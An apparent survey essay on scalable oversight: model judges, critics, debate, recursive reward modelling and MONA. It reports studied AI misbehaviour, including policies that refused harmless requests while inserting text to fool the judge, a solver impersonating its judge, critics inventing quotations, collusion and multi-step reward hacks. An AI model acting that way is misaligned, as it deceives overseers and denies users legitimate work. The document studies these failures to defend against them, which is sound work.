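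both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. In one set of tests, in which Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, ρ averaged 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. If both models wrongly accept 10% of false claims, switching to a different family reduces the chance that both are wrong from 4.2% to 3.3%. But if the model from the other family wrongly accepts 15%, the chance is 4.3%, and the switch has gained nothing.

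Pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families accepted the same false claims at similar rates. Across 15 open-weight models and five datasets, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs. Another way of reading the verdicts gave 8.4% and 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer has more to gain from testing particular pairs than from following a rule about families.

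These studies measure how often models make the same mistake, and don't show that a policy trained on a similar model's verdicts ends up worse. Another experiment by Goel and colleagues comes closer to testing this. They fine-tuned stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger models began with an average accuracy of 75.1% and finished at 82.5%, surpassing their weaker teachers, which scored 79.2% after training on the tasks. Students gained more when they and their teachers had initially made different mistakes, although this link became much weaker once Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy.

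### Sending only some items to people

A developer might combine model labels, for their low cost, with human labels, for their quality. Lee and colleagues tried the simplest version, training a reward model on both kinds of label for the same set of summaries. People preferred the resulting policy to the original policy 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone, a difference that chance could explain. Lee and colleagues suggest collecting far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then refining the policy with human labels, but tested neither.

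It may be more efficient to save human attention for the items that are hard for models, and disagreement between models is the obvious way to identify them. In Kohli's data, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and their verdict was right on 90.9% of those. If people had judged only the other 681 items, they would have seen about 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes. However, they would still have had to judge about two-thirds of the items, and they would have missed the 29 or so mistakes on which the judges were unanimous.

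Developers with a smaller budget will probably use two models and send people only the items on which the models disagree. In the example above, two models from the same family each wrongly accept 10% of false claims, and disagreement exposes only 58% of either model's errors. Nobody would review the other 42%, because both models would have accepted those claims.

Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector on the models' internal activity to find false claims among those that both models accept. Given one false claim and one true one, their best detector rated the false one as more likely to be false 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only 64–66% of the time on new datasets, where guessing would score 50%. A developer could use such a detector to decide which claims people should check first, but not which ones are safe to skip.

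### Accuracy on a test and usefulness in training

Developers usually choose an evaluator by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of answers with known verdicts. But the benchmark doesn't include the answers that a policy will write after training against the evaluator, so a high score doesn't guarantee good results in training.

Lee and colleagues observed that, in one case, the reward model that better predicted human preferences led to a policy whose summaries people liked less. They trained two reward models on labels from the same language model. It produced one set of labels from brief instructions, and the other from detailed instructions and a request to reason first. The reward model trained on the first set predicted human preferences with 77.9% accuracy, against 74.2% for the second. But in a direct comparison, people preferred the summaries from the policy trained with the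 second reward model 59% of the time.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced a benchmark for reward models and also reports results for policies trained with them. For one group of eight reward models, benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, while the trained policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. The policies scored so closely that their order may be mostly luck, but the extra 13 points on the benchmark led to no visible improvement. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can predict individual users' preferences, found a rank correlation of only 0.37 between its own scores and the quality of the trained policies. For two other benchmarks, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.14.

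One reason is that accuracy doesn't measure how finely a judge distinguishes between answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had judges grade medical and scientific answers against rubrics, either with true or false for each criterion or with a rating from 0 to 10. With the stronger of their two judges, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, but led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons. Most of the gains were small. Ratings produced fewer ties. True-or-false verdicts often give several answers the same total, and a group of answers with identical scores gives GRPO no training signal.

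In the same study, policies did best in 12 of 16 settings when the judge gave its verdict before its critique, although reasoning first had helped Lee and colleagues' labeller. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to a wrong verdict. That would explain why writing the critique first did worse, but not why adding one afterwards usually did better than writing none. A critique can't change a verdict already given, so this advantage must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance.

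Liu and colleagues ran a larger test with a strong open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, used the smaller judges' scores to train policies, and had the gold judge score the results. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, and some of those had learned by copying the gold judge's written reasoning. In the table, 100 would mean perfect agreement with the gold judge.

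| Small judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score of policies trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by RL alone | 86.0 | Stayed low |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Became very high |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Became very high |

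Agreement would not have helped in choosing among these judges. The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while one with the lowest led to very high gold scores. Using larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the hacking, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

### A judge that rewarded refusals

The high gold scores were also unreliable. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of the top-scoring policies and found that it consistently refused harmless requests, such as a request for an essay, and added text that misled the judge into approving of the refusal. The gold judge kept giving these answers high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions specifically to prevent this.

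The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's, this policy won about 90% of the time. With only 8 billion parameters, it ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. It won 39% of the time on harder prompts. Policies built on two other base models did worse on the benchmark, so not every policy will learn such a powerful trick.

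The small judges that copied the gold judge's reasoning probably picked up some of its weaknesses. A policy that learned to fool one of them could then fool the gold judge too, which raised the gold score. The other small judges had weaknesses that the gold judge didn't share, so the gold score exposed the hacking. If this is right, a second model is most useful as a check when it differs from the judge used in training, and a high score from a similar model is weak evidence that training went well.

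### Where the evaluator's standard comes from

The standards that model evaluators apply come largely from people. The objection that these evaluators are circular, because one model decides what is good and another confirms that it decided well, is therefore mostly wrong about where the standards come from. People wrote the principles used in Constitutional AI, as Jiang and colleagues note, and the models that apply such principles learned from human writing and often from human ratings. Lee and colleagues chose their labeller's instructions by checking its labels against people's.

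The standard a model evaluator applies may come from people the developer has never met. Jiang and colleagues describe many projects that take their preference labels from commercial models such as GPT-4. A developer who does this adopts the choices of another company's raters and researchers, and usually can't read the instructions those raters followed. Even when the developer supplies written principles, the evaluator still has habits that nobody on the project chose. This may be why the medical judges still showed self-preference after the rubric was removed.

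The objection is stronger when models are also used to check the results. Zhang and colleagues measured their judges' accuracy against the majority verdict of three stronger models, one of which also graded the trained policies. Li and colleagues used the same model to write their extra training conversations and to judge the results. Such experiments can show that one model agrees with another, but an error that all the models share will look like success. Liu and colleagues could easily have concluded that they had trained an excellent creative writer if they had not read the outputs.

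Breaking the circle requires evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. Such evidence can come from human judgment, as with Kohli's 100 human verdicts per item, from running a program to see whether it works, or from logic. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one, even if no one knows which. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone were enough to prove that at least 11% were. The check misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so training a model to be consistent would hide its errors from this test without correcting them.

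For most open-ended work, the remaining check is to have a person read a random sample of answers. Lee and colleagues go further for fields such as medicine, law and employment, where they think the judgments of carefully trained human experts should be the gold standard. If 3% of the answers an evaluator approves are bad in a way the reader can recognise, a random sample of just 100 approved answers has a 95% chance of including at least one bad one. The sample should include answers on which all the models agree, because any mistakes the models share will be there.

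The reader also has to keep sampling as training continues. The gold scores of Liu and colleagues' policies rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, probably because the policies had found a winning trick, so a clean sample at step 500 would have been weak evidence about the finished policy. Anyone could recognise those refusals as useless, but if a policy learned to cite the wrong clause of a contract in fluent legal prose, the account manager could read all 100 samples and approve every one.

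## Human raters assisted by models

Developers can give a human rater a model that searches for problems, generates arguments against the agent or does part of the checking. The rater still gives the approval, but with more information. For example, a rater who can't spot a wrongly cited contract clause might spot it if she were shown the contract.

### What the agent knew when it acted

An overseer can be more capable than an agent and still not know something the agent knew when it acted. Paul Christiano named this the informed oversight problem.

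Suppose a developer trains an agent to write original stories, and a novelist rates them. She writes better than the agent, but she can't recognise passages copied from an obscure book that was in its training data and that she has never read. She gives the agent's own stories 0.6 and a chapter copied from the book 0.9, so training favours copying. If the agent had looked the book up, the developer could find the lookup in the agent's records, but reproducing a memorised chapter leaves no such record.

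Arbital's *Informed oversight* says that approval creates the right incentive if it is an estimate of an action's true value that is efficient relative to the agent, which roughly means that the agent can't predict which way the overseer will be wrong. The overseer here fails this condition because the agent can predict that she will overrate the copied chapter.

Sometimes the agent can prove that its action is good. In one of Arbital's examples, an agent fills in a few squares of a Sudoku. The overseer can solve the puzzle herself but can't tell whether those squares fit any solution, so the agent shows her the completed grid. In another, the agent must produce a picture with no secret message. Decoding a message would prove the picture bad, but there is no short proof that a picture is clean. Similarly, a story can be proved copied by showing its source, but there is no comparable proof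 that it is original. The novelist needs arguments against the story, and its author has no incentive to supply them.

Rewarding the agent for explaining itself doesn't solve this. Suppose an informative explanation adds a bonus of 0.2. An original story with an explanation gets 0.8, and a copied chapter with an explanation that admits the copying might get 0.3, but a copied chapter with no explanation still gets 0.9. William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that the bonus fails when a good explanation would lower the rating. A bigger bonus distorts the agent's behavior in a different way, because the agent can choose an action that gives it a lot to explain.

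In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposes an incentive that works even when detection is unlikely. Suppose the novelist compares each story with one random book from a library of 10,000 that is certain to include the source. If copying earns the agent 0.3 points and she catches it once in 10,000 times, the penalty has to exceed 3,000 points. Saunders assumes that the developer can describe a set of hints, such as the books in this library, that always includes a revealing one, and that the agent correctly models the rule. The second assumption is hard to satisfy in RL, because a policy that learns only from the rewards it receives could copy thousands of stories before it was first penalized.

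### A model that writes critiques

A more direct approach is to have a second model, the critic, read the agent's answer and write down what is wrong with it. The rater reads the answer and the critique, decides which criticisms are right, and scores the answer. Her scores become more accurate if the critic finds flaws she would have missed and she can tell real flaws from invented ones. The method works well for plagiarism, because once the critic names the copied book, the rater can check the answer against it.

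Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI models to critique summaries, using critiques written by people (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). In one example, a summary describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. When people wrote deliberately misleading summaries for the study, assisted raters found the planted flaw 50% more often.

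Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. This suggests that critics can keep up with the agents they criticise. But the researchers also compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could state the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap narrowed as models grew, so large models may still have relevant knowledge that their critiques don't convey to the rater.

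McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, described the bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Contractors may overlook bugs when rating critiques, just as they may when rating code, so inserting a bug let them check whether each critique caught an error they already knew about.

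Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors. The human critics had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that earlier raters had marked as flawless.

CriticGPT also invented bugs, and its longer critiques included more real bugs and more imaginary ones. In one test, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it, often deleting comments and less often adding them. The edited critiques included about as many real bugs as CriticGPT's own and fewer imaginary ones, so the contractors helped mainly by removing false reports.

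A critique can also pull raters towards its own verdict. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four reviewers worked from the same AI-written critique of a conference paper. They rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial with one paper and four reviewers proves very little on its own, but crowdworkers who saw a model's suggested labels also moved towards those labels.

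### Two models that debate before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two models of equal ability argue for opposing answers, and a judge reads the transcript and picks the winner. Each model is rewarded for convincing the judge, so if one makes a false claim, the other gains by attacking it. The dispute should narrow until it reaches a claim the judge can check herself. In the plagiarism case, debate supplies the missing incentive to find the book, because the opponent wins by finding it.

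The judge gives the final approval. Debate improves that approval only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones and both models are really trying to win.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, give two reasons to discount some of those results. In several experiments the judge couldn't see the text the question was about, so debaters may have helped mainly by quoting it. Forcing a consultant to defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen also understates how well consultancy can work.

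Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with three short turns each, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the debates seem to have done more to correct false beliefs than to make people reliable judges. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

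Model judges gained less consistently from debate. In one set of tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop may be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a weak judge model. One model wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows the gain over consultancy in macro-F1, a score that weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

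| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Code | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

In the top three rows, judges approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In the bottom two, the critic was hardly better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution. Once those judges had a critic to read, they also did much less checking of their own and summarised its opinion instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test both conditions before relying on a critic.

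Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique. For judging a fixed set of answers, a full debate may be a needlessly elaborate way to get such a critique.

Some judges may be too weak to follow an argument. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step towards a consensus, which the judge then checked. For one pair of models, this beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge and lost to it by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger ones. However, the cooperative format doesn't address mistakes that both models make, because they then have no disagreement to resolve.

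### A task split into parts

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method called recursive reward modelling. A person first trains an agent on a task she can judge unaided. That agent then helps her judge a second agent on a harder task, the second helps her judge a third, and so on.

One example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading and rating whole novels would take the user far too long, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose, and she uses their reports to rate the novel. She can train the helpers herself, because it is easier to tell whether a plot summary is accurate than whether a novel is good.

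The user still gives the final approval, but her helpers do a larger share of the evaluation at each stage. For this to work, each helper's task has to be simpler than the task it supports. The list of parts also has to be complete, because the agent can let anything missing from the list deteriorate. For example, a novel copied word for word from an obscure book would pass all four checks. Leike and colleagues suggest having another agent look for omissions in the list. They leave open whether the helpers' mistakes would grow from one stage to the next or could be reduced, for instance by using several helpers at once.

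Developers can also split a judgment between human experts. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with questions that no single expert can answer, but where an expert may be able to rule out an option in her own field. Developers can use these exclusions to estimate a model's accuracy even though no expert knows the answers. Suppose each question has four options, and the option an expert rules out is equally likely to be any of the three wrong ones. When the model answers wrongly, it will pick the excluded option a third of the time. If it picks excluded options on 10% of questions, it must be wrong on about 30%.

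### Oversight as the capability gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the overseen model becomes more capable than its overseer. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and work like Bradley–Terry scores on a larger numerical scale. An overseer has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with the same rating and a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. Because general ability doesn't translate directly into skill at overseeing or evading oversight, Engels and colleagues had models play both roles in four games and plotted the models' ratings in each role against a public measure of general ability.

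On the main set of debate questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. But when one model hid a malicious flaw, or backdoor, in a program and another inspected it, extra ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. This was mostly because stronger attackers were better at writing backdoors that worked. They weren't better at hiding them.

A developer might cross a large gap in small steps, using a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so five steps that each succeed 90% of the time give an overall chance of 59%. More steps make each gap smaller but add more chances to fail, and Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game. For a total gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0%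 for backdoors and 9.4% in a simulated AI escape. The chances fell further for stronger systems.

These figures aren't forecasts, since they come from representing a whole step of oversight as a single game, while a real developer can inspect many of a model's actions before trusting it. The differences between the games are more informative, because they suggest that the choice of procedure matters as much as the size of the gap.

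### Training a policy on the assisted judgment

The experiments so far measured how many flaws people found or how accurately a judge chose. As with model evaluators, accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't guarantee good results in training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained the debaters, which raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but it assigned them the answers they argued for, so it didn't test whether their own answers improved.

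In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) sampled many answers and kept those that won debates. Adding a critic made the winning answers more accurate, but optimising the critic as well added little.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used full RL at Google DeepMind to train a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The same network, with a different prompt, wrote a critique of each solution, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was correct. The judge voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver's turn received a reward of 0.75 and the critic's turn received 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run.

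| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| The known right answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the top and bottom rows. Its larger benefit came after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, whereas with the critic it stayed near its peak. A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training, so a policy that stays good matters more than two extra points. The solver learned to insert text impersonating the judge or the critic only when it trained without a critic. By 30% of the way through that training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text.

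Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. With this weaker judge, letting the solver reply to the critique did help, raising accuracy almost to that of the normal judge with a single critique. Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit from rebuttals, but they tested fixed models, and rebuttals may matter more when the critic is learning to exploit the judge.

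*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* reports a smaller experiment in which solutions to mathematics problems improved more with debate than with consultancy when the judge was weak. But the critic learned to denounce correct solutions in emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more of them. In the longer version of the game, the critic would first agree with the solution and then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

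No person judged anything in these training runs, so the evidence that help from models improves human judgment and the evidence that it improves a policy come from different experiments, and the policy experiments cover only mathematics. In a post that shares the DeepMind paper's title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to design the rules of the debate and audit the results, because human judgments of very long tasks are too slow for RL.

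### Helpers that share the agent's errors

A helper can't correct a false belief that it shares with the agent, and models often share false beliefs. Training can also create new blind spots that several judges share. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a policy trained on its own judgments of school mathematics problems, and its approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed near 20%. After training, judges from three model families unanimously accepted 255 answers that they hadn't all accepted before, including 117 that none of them had accepted.

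The DeepMind experiment suggests a partial reply, because its critic had the same weights as the solver and still reduced hacking. Reward hacking often exploits something that the agent knows and the judge doesn't, so a helper with the agent's knowledge can supply what the judge is missing. A copy of the story-writing agent has also memorised the obscure book, so it may well be able to name the source.

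The copy must also have a reason to name it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win, and that misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. They hope to start debate training before models are misaligned enough to collude, but that doesn't help a developer who already suspects the model.

### Wrong arguments that win

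Persuasion is a problem even without collusion. In DeepMind's early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and accuracy fell sharply. Limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capitals, and it made up quotations when the judge was the weakened one.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton reply that the critic's honesty mostly doesn't matter. They keep only the solver's first answer once training ends, so the critic can argue like a defence lawyer, regardless of guilt, as long as the solver improves. The smaller experiment gives this some support, since solutions kept improving while the judge got worse. But the argument holds only if good answers still score higher than bad ones. If the critic could talk the judge out of every answer, the solver would have nothing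 to learn from. In mathematics, a sound solution is at least easier to defend, but Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell good arguments from plausible ones on subjective questions.

### Flaws that no single part reveals

Suppose the renewals agent sends a client thirty emails, each hinting at a refund a little more strongly than the last, but none promising one. A helper that checks them one by one will approve all thirty. A critic in a debate does little better if it has to quote the offending passage, because every passage looks harmless.

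Long arguments raise a similar difficulty, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. If an argument has 100 steps and each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. Yet an honest critic that can't locate the error and must challenge one step will almost always pick a sound one and lose.

One remedy is to add a question about the whole, such as what the client would believe after reading all thirty emails. That works if someone thinks of the question, which is why Leike and colleagues want an agent to look for omissions. Another remedy is prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and other colleagues proposed in 2025. Elasky and colleagues describe it as aiming to reduce the risk from persuasive arguments that a judge can't easily evaluate. The DeepMind training runs don't show whether either remedy would work, because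 their judge could read each solution in full.

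## Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

Critiques and debates protect against a hack only if a judge eventually recognises it, and she may never recognise one spread across thirty emails that hint at a refund. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) changes how the agent learns from the judge, without changing the judge herself. The agent is rewarded for what she thinks of each email when it is sent, and not for the renewal that the email helps bring about weeks later. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to plant a hint in one email for a later email to exploit, even if nobody would ever have noticed.

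### Hacks that take one step and hacks that take several

Farquhar and colleagues call a hack single-step if the agent receives a high reward for one undesired action. Sycophancy is an example, since one flattering reply is enough. In a multi-step hack, the agent earns a high return by following an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response that it could react to, so a step might be one chat message, one web request or a long piece of work.

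Suppose the renewals agent's reward depends on a client satisfaction survey. Flattering a client to get a better score is a single-step hack. But the agent could also delete the survey's critical questions in March and send the survey in April. Deleting the questions earns nothing by itself, and sending the original survey would earn an ordinary score, so this hack needs both steps.

Multi-step hacks are harder to catch partly because there are so many possible plans. If an agent has ten options at each step, there are ten billion possible ten-step plans. Early steps can also corrupt the evidence the overseer uses to judge later ones, as the edited survey does, or lead to situations so unfamiliar that she can't tell good from bad.

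MONA does nothing about single-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues defend the method on practical grounds, arguing that these hacks are often easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones, as long as the designer keeps each step small enough to evaluate. A single step that rewrites a company's whole accounting system may be as hard to judge as any plan.

### What each method rewards

For an action at step 0, ordinary RL maximises the expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, while myopic optimisation keeps only r₀. By itself, this would make the corridor robot take the coin and ignore the door, so MONA adds a reward that looks ahead:

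I₀ + A₀

I₀ is the immediate reward for the action. A₀ is the non-myopic approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. If an overseer who knows about the door gives the first step to the right an approval of 4, the robot learns to go right, because 4 is more than 1. It can learn this without ever having reached the door, since the foresight comes from the overseer.

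Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval requires few changes to ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues record episodes as usual, split each one into single-step episodes, add approval to the reward if it isn't already included, and then run a standard policy update.

The methods differ when an early action makes a later reward easier to get. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and its reward for the program depends on passing its own tests.

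| Tests the agent writes | Approval of the tests | Reward for the code | Total that ordinary RL compares | Score that MONA compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Under ordinary RL without discounting, the agent learns to write trivial tests because they lead to a total reward of 1.8, compared with 1.5 for thorough tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on that step's own reward, which is 0.9 for thorough tests and 0.8 for trivial ones, so the agent learns to write thorough tests. MONA still trains the agent to write code that passes the tests, but the reward for the code affects only how the agent writes code. The MONA agent gets a lower total reward, 1.5, but probably writes a better program.

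Heavy discounting would also work here, but only with γ below 0.25, and a developer who hasn't noticed the hack can't work out that threshold.

The overseer in this example only has to like thorough tests slightly better than trivial ones; she doesn't have to know that trivial tests make the code easier to fake. If she gave both kinds 0.85, MONA would favour neither, and the agent would tend to keep whatever habit it started with. If she preferred trivial tests because they are easier to read, MONA would teach the agent to write them. MONA removes the extra 0.4 points that trivial tests earn at the second step, but it can't correct her opinion of the tests.

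### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues formalise the argument with a causal influence diagram, which has an arrow from each action, state or reward to whatever it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for a single decision, such an incentive exists exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to a reward the agent is maximising.

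The MONA paper applies this test to both methods in Theorem 3.1. Let s₀ be the state in which the overseer judges the action, and s₁, s₂ and so on the states that follow. An ordinary RL agent has a control incentive over all these states and all the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. A MONA agent has one over s₀, I₀ and A₀, but not over any later state or reward.

The proof follows the causal arrows from an action to the rewards. The action affects s₀, which affects s₁, and so on until the end of the episode, with a reward at each state. Ordinary RL counts all those rewards, so every state lies on a path to a reward the agent is maximising. The arrows are the same under MONA, and trivial tests still make the code easier to write. But the reward for the code doesn't count when the agent is trained on writing the tests, so no path through a later state leads to a reward that counts.

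The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence A₀, for instance by persuading a rater that an action will turn out well when it won't. The theorem also assumes that the diagram is correct, and in particular that approval doesn't depend on what happens later.

The theorem also covers only what training rewards, which may differ from what the trained network does. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model could pursue a multi-step hack because of a character it acquired in some other way, and they say that MONA offers no guarantee, even with perfect optimisation. Richard Ngo raised a related objection to myopic training in 2020.

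The paper also has two results on how capable a MONA agent can be. If the approval matches the value function of the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that is just as good. If it matches the value function of an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every starting point. This is because the agent picks whichever action would be best if the expert took over afterwards, whereas an imitator picks the action the expert would have taken. Both results measure success by the reward, so they don't show whether the reward is right.

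### Horizons longer than one step

Developers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode. In M-step myopia, the agent maximises the expected value of

I₀ + γI₁ + … + γᴹI_M + A_(M+1)

The agent therefore plans only a few steps ahead and relies on the overseer's approval for everything beyond. With discounting alone, at γ = 0.9, a reward 20 steps away still counts for 12% of its value. M-step myopia gives immediate rewards their usual weight up to the cut-off and none after it.

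A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and gives it more room for multi-step hacks, but neither effect is certain. David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, gave a counterexample in a podcast interview with Filan, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. One route gives rewards of roughly 1, −10 and 100 over three steps, and the other gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that considers only one step correctly takes the first route. An agent that considers two steps compares −9 with 9 and takes the second. An agent that considers all three compares 91 with −91 and takes the first again.

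For the same reason, a short horizon doesn't strictly rule out long hacks. If the preparation for a hack happens to look good within the horizon, the agent may prepare by accident and end up close enough to finish the hack. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such plans. They also warn that any horizon longer than one step complicates the incentives, because the score of the agent's earlier actions then depends on its later actions, which training is also changing.

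Choosing a horizon is closely related to choosing the size of a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step short enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately and, by a safe margin, too short for the agent to do unacceptable harm. A weak agent might be able to take long steps safely, but they don't know how short the steps would have to be for a strongly superhuman one. Lindner suggested finding the limit by analysing possible threats and testing how well overseers judge work of different lengths. If that is right, better critics and debates would also let developers use longer steps.

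### RLHF and process supervision

RLHF for chatbots already optimises each reply without regard to later ones, and Lindner told Filan that it is "kind of MONA already". Ordinary RL and MONA differ more when an agent has a long task. A developer using ordinary RL might let a research agent work for a day and score the final result. With MONA, the developer might let it work for an hour and have an overseer judge whether its approach is promising.

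In RLHF, a rater can also wait to see whether a client renewed before scoring an email. MONA doesn't allow this, although the agent can still receive an immediate reward from its environment.

The relation to process supervision is harder to state because researchers have used the term for several procedures. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used a version that was already myopic. The policy generated 96 candidates for the next step of a school mathematics solution, a reward model picked the one most likely to be correct so far, and the solution continued from there. The researchers then trained the policy to imitate the chosen steps. Each step was its own episode, so no step received credit for what came after it.

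Myopic optimisation did only slightly worse on these problems. Its final answers were wrong 12.9% of the time, compared with 12.7% when the policy wrote 96 complete solutions and a reward model trained on final answers picked the best. Among solutions with correct answers, 3.8% contained a reasoning error with the myopic method and 3.4% with the other. School mathematics is an easy case for step-by-step approval, though, since a person can usually tell whether a line of arithmetic is right.

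*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) also used labels on individual steps, but it tested the resulting reward model by having it choose the best of 500 finished solutions. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reports that such a model chose correct solutions more often than one trained on final answers, and that the gap grew with the number of solutions to choose from. Choosing among finished solutions doesn't train the policy, so these results don't show how a policy should learn from step-level rewards.

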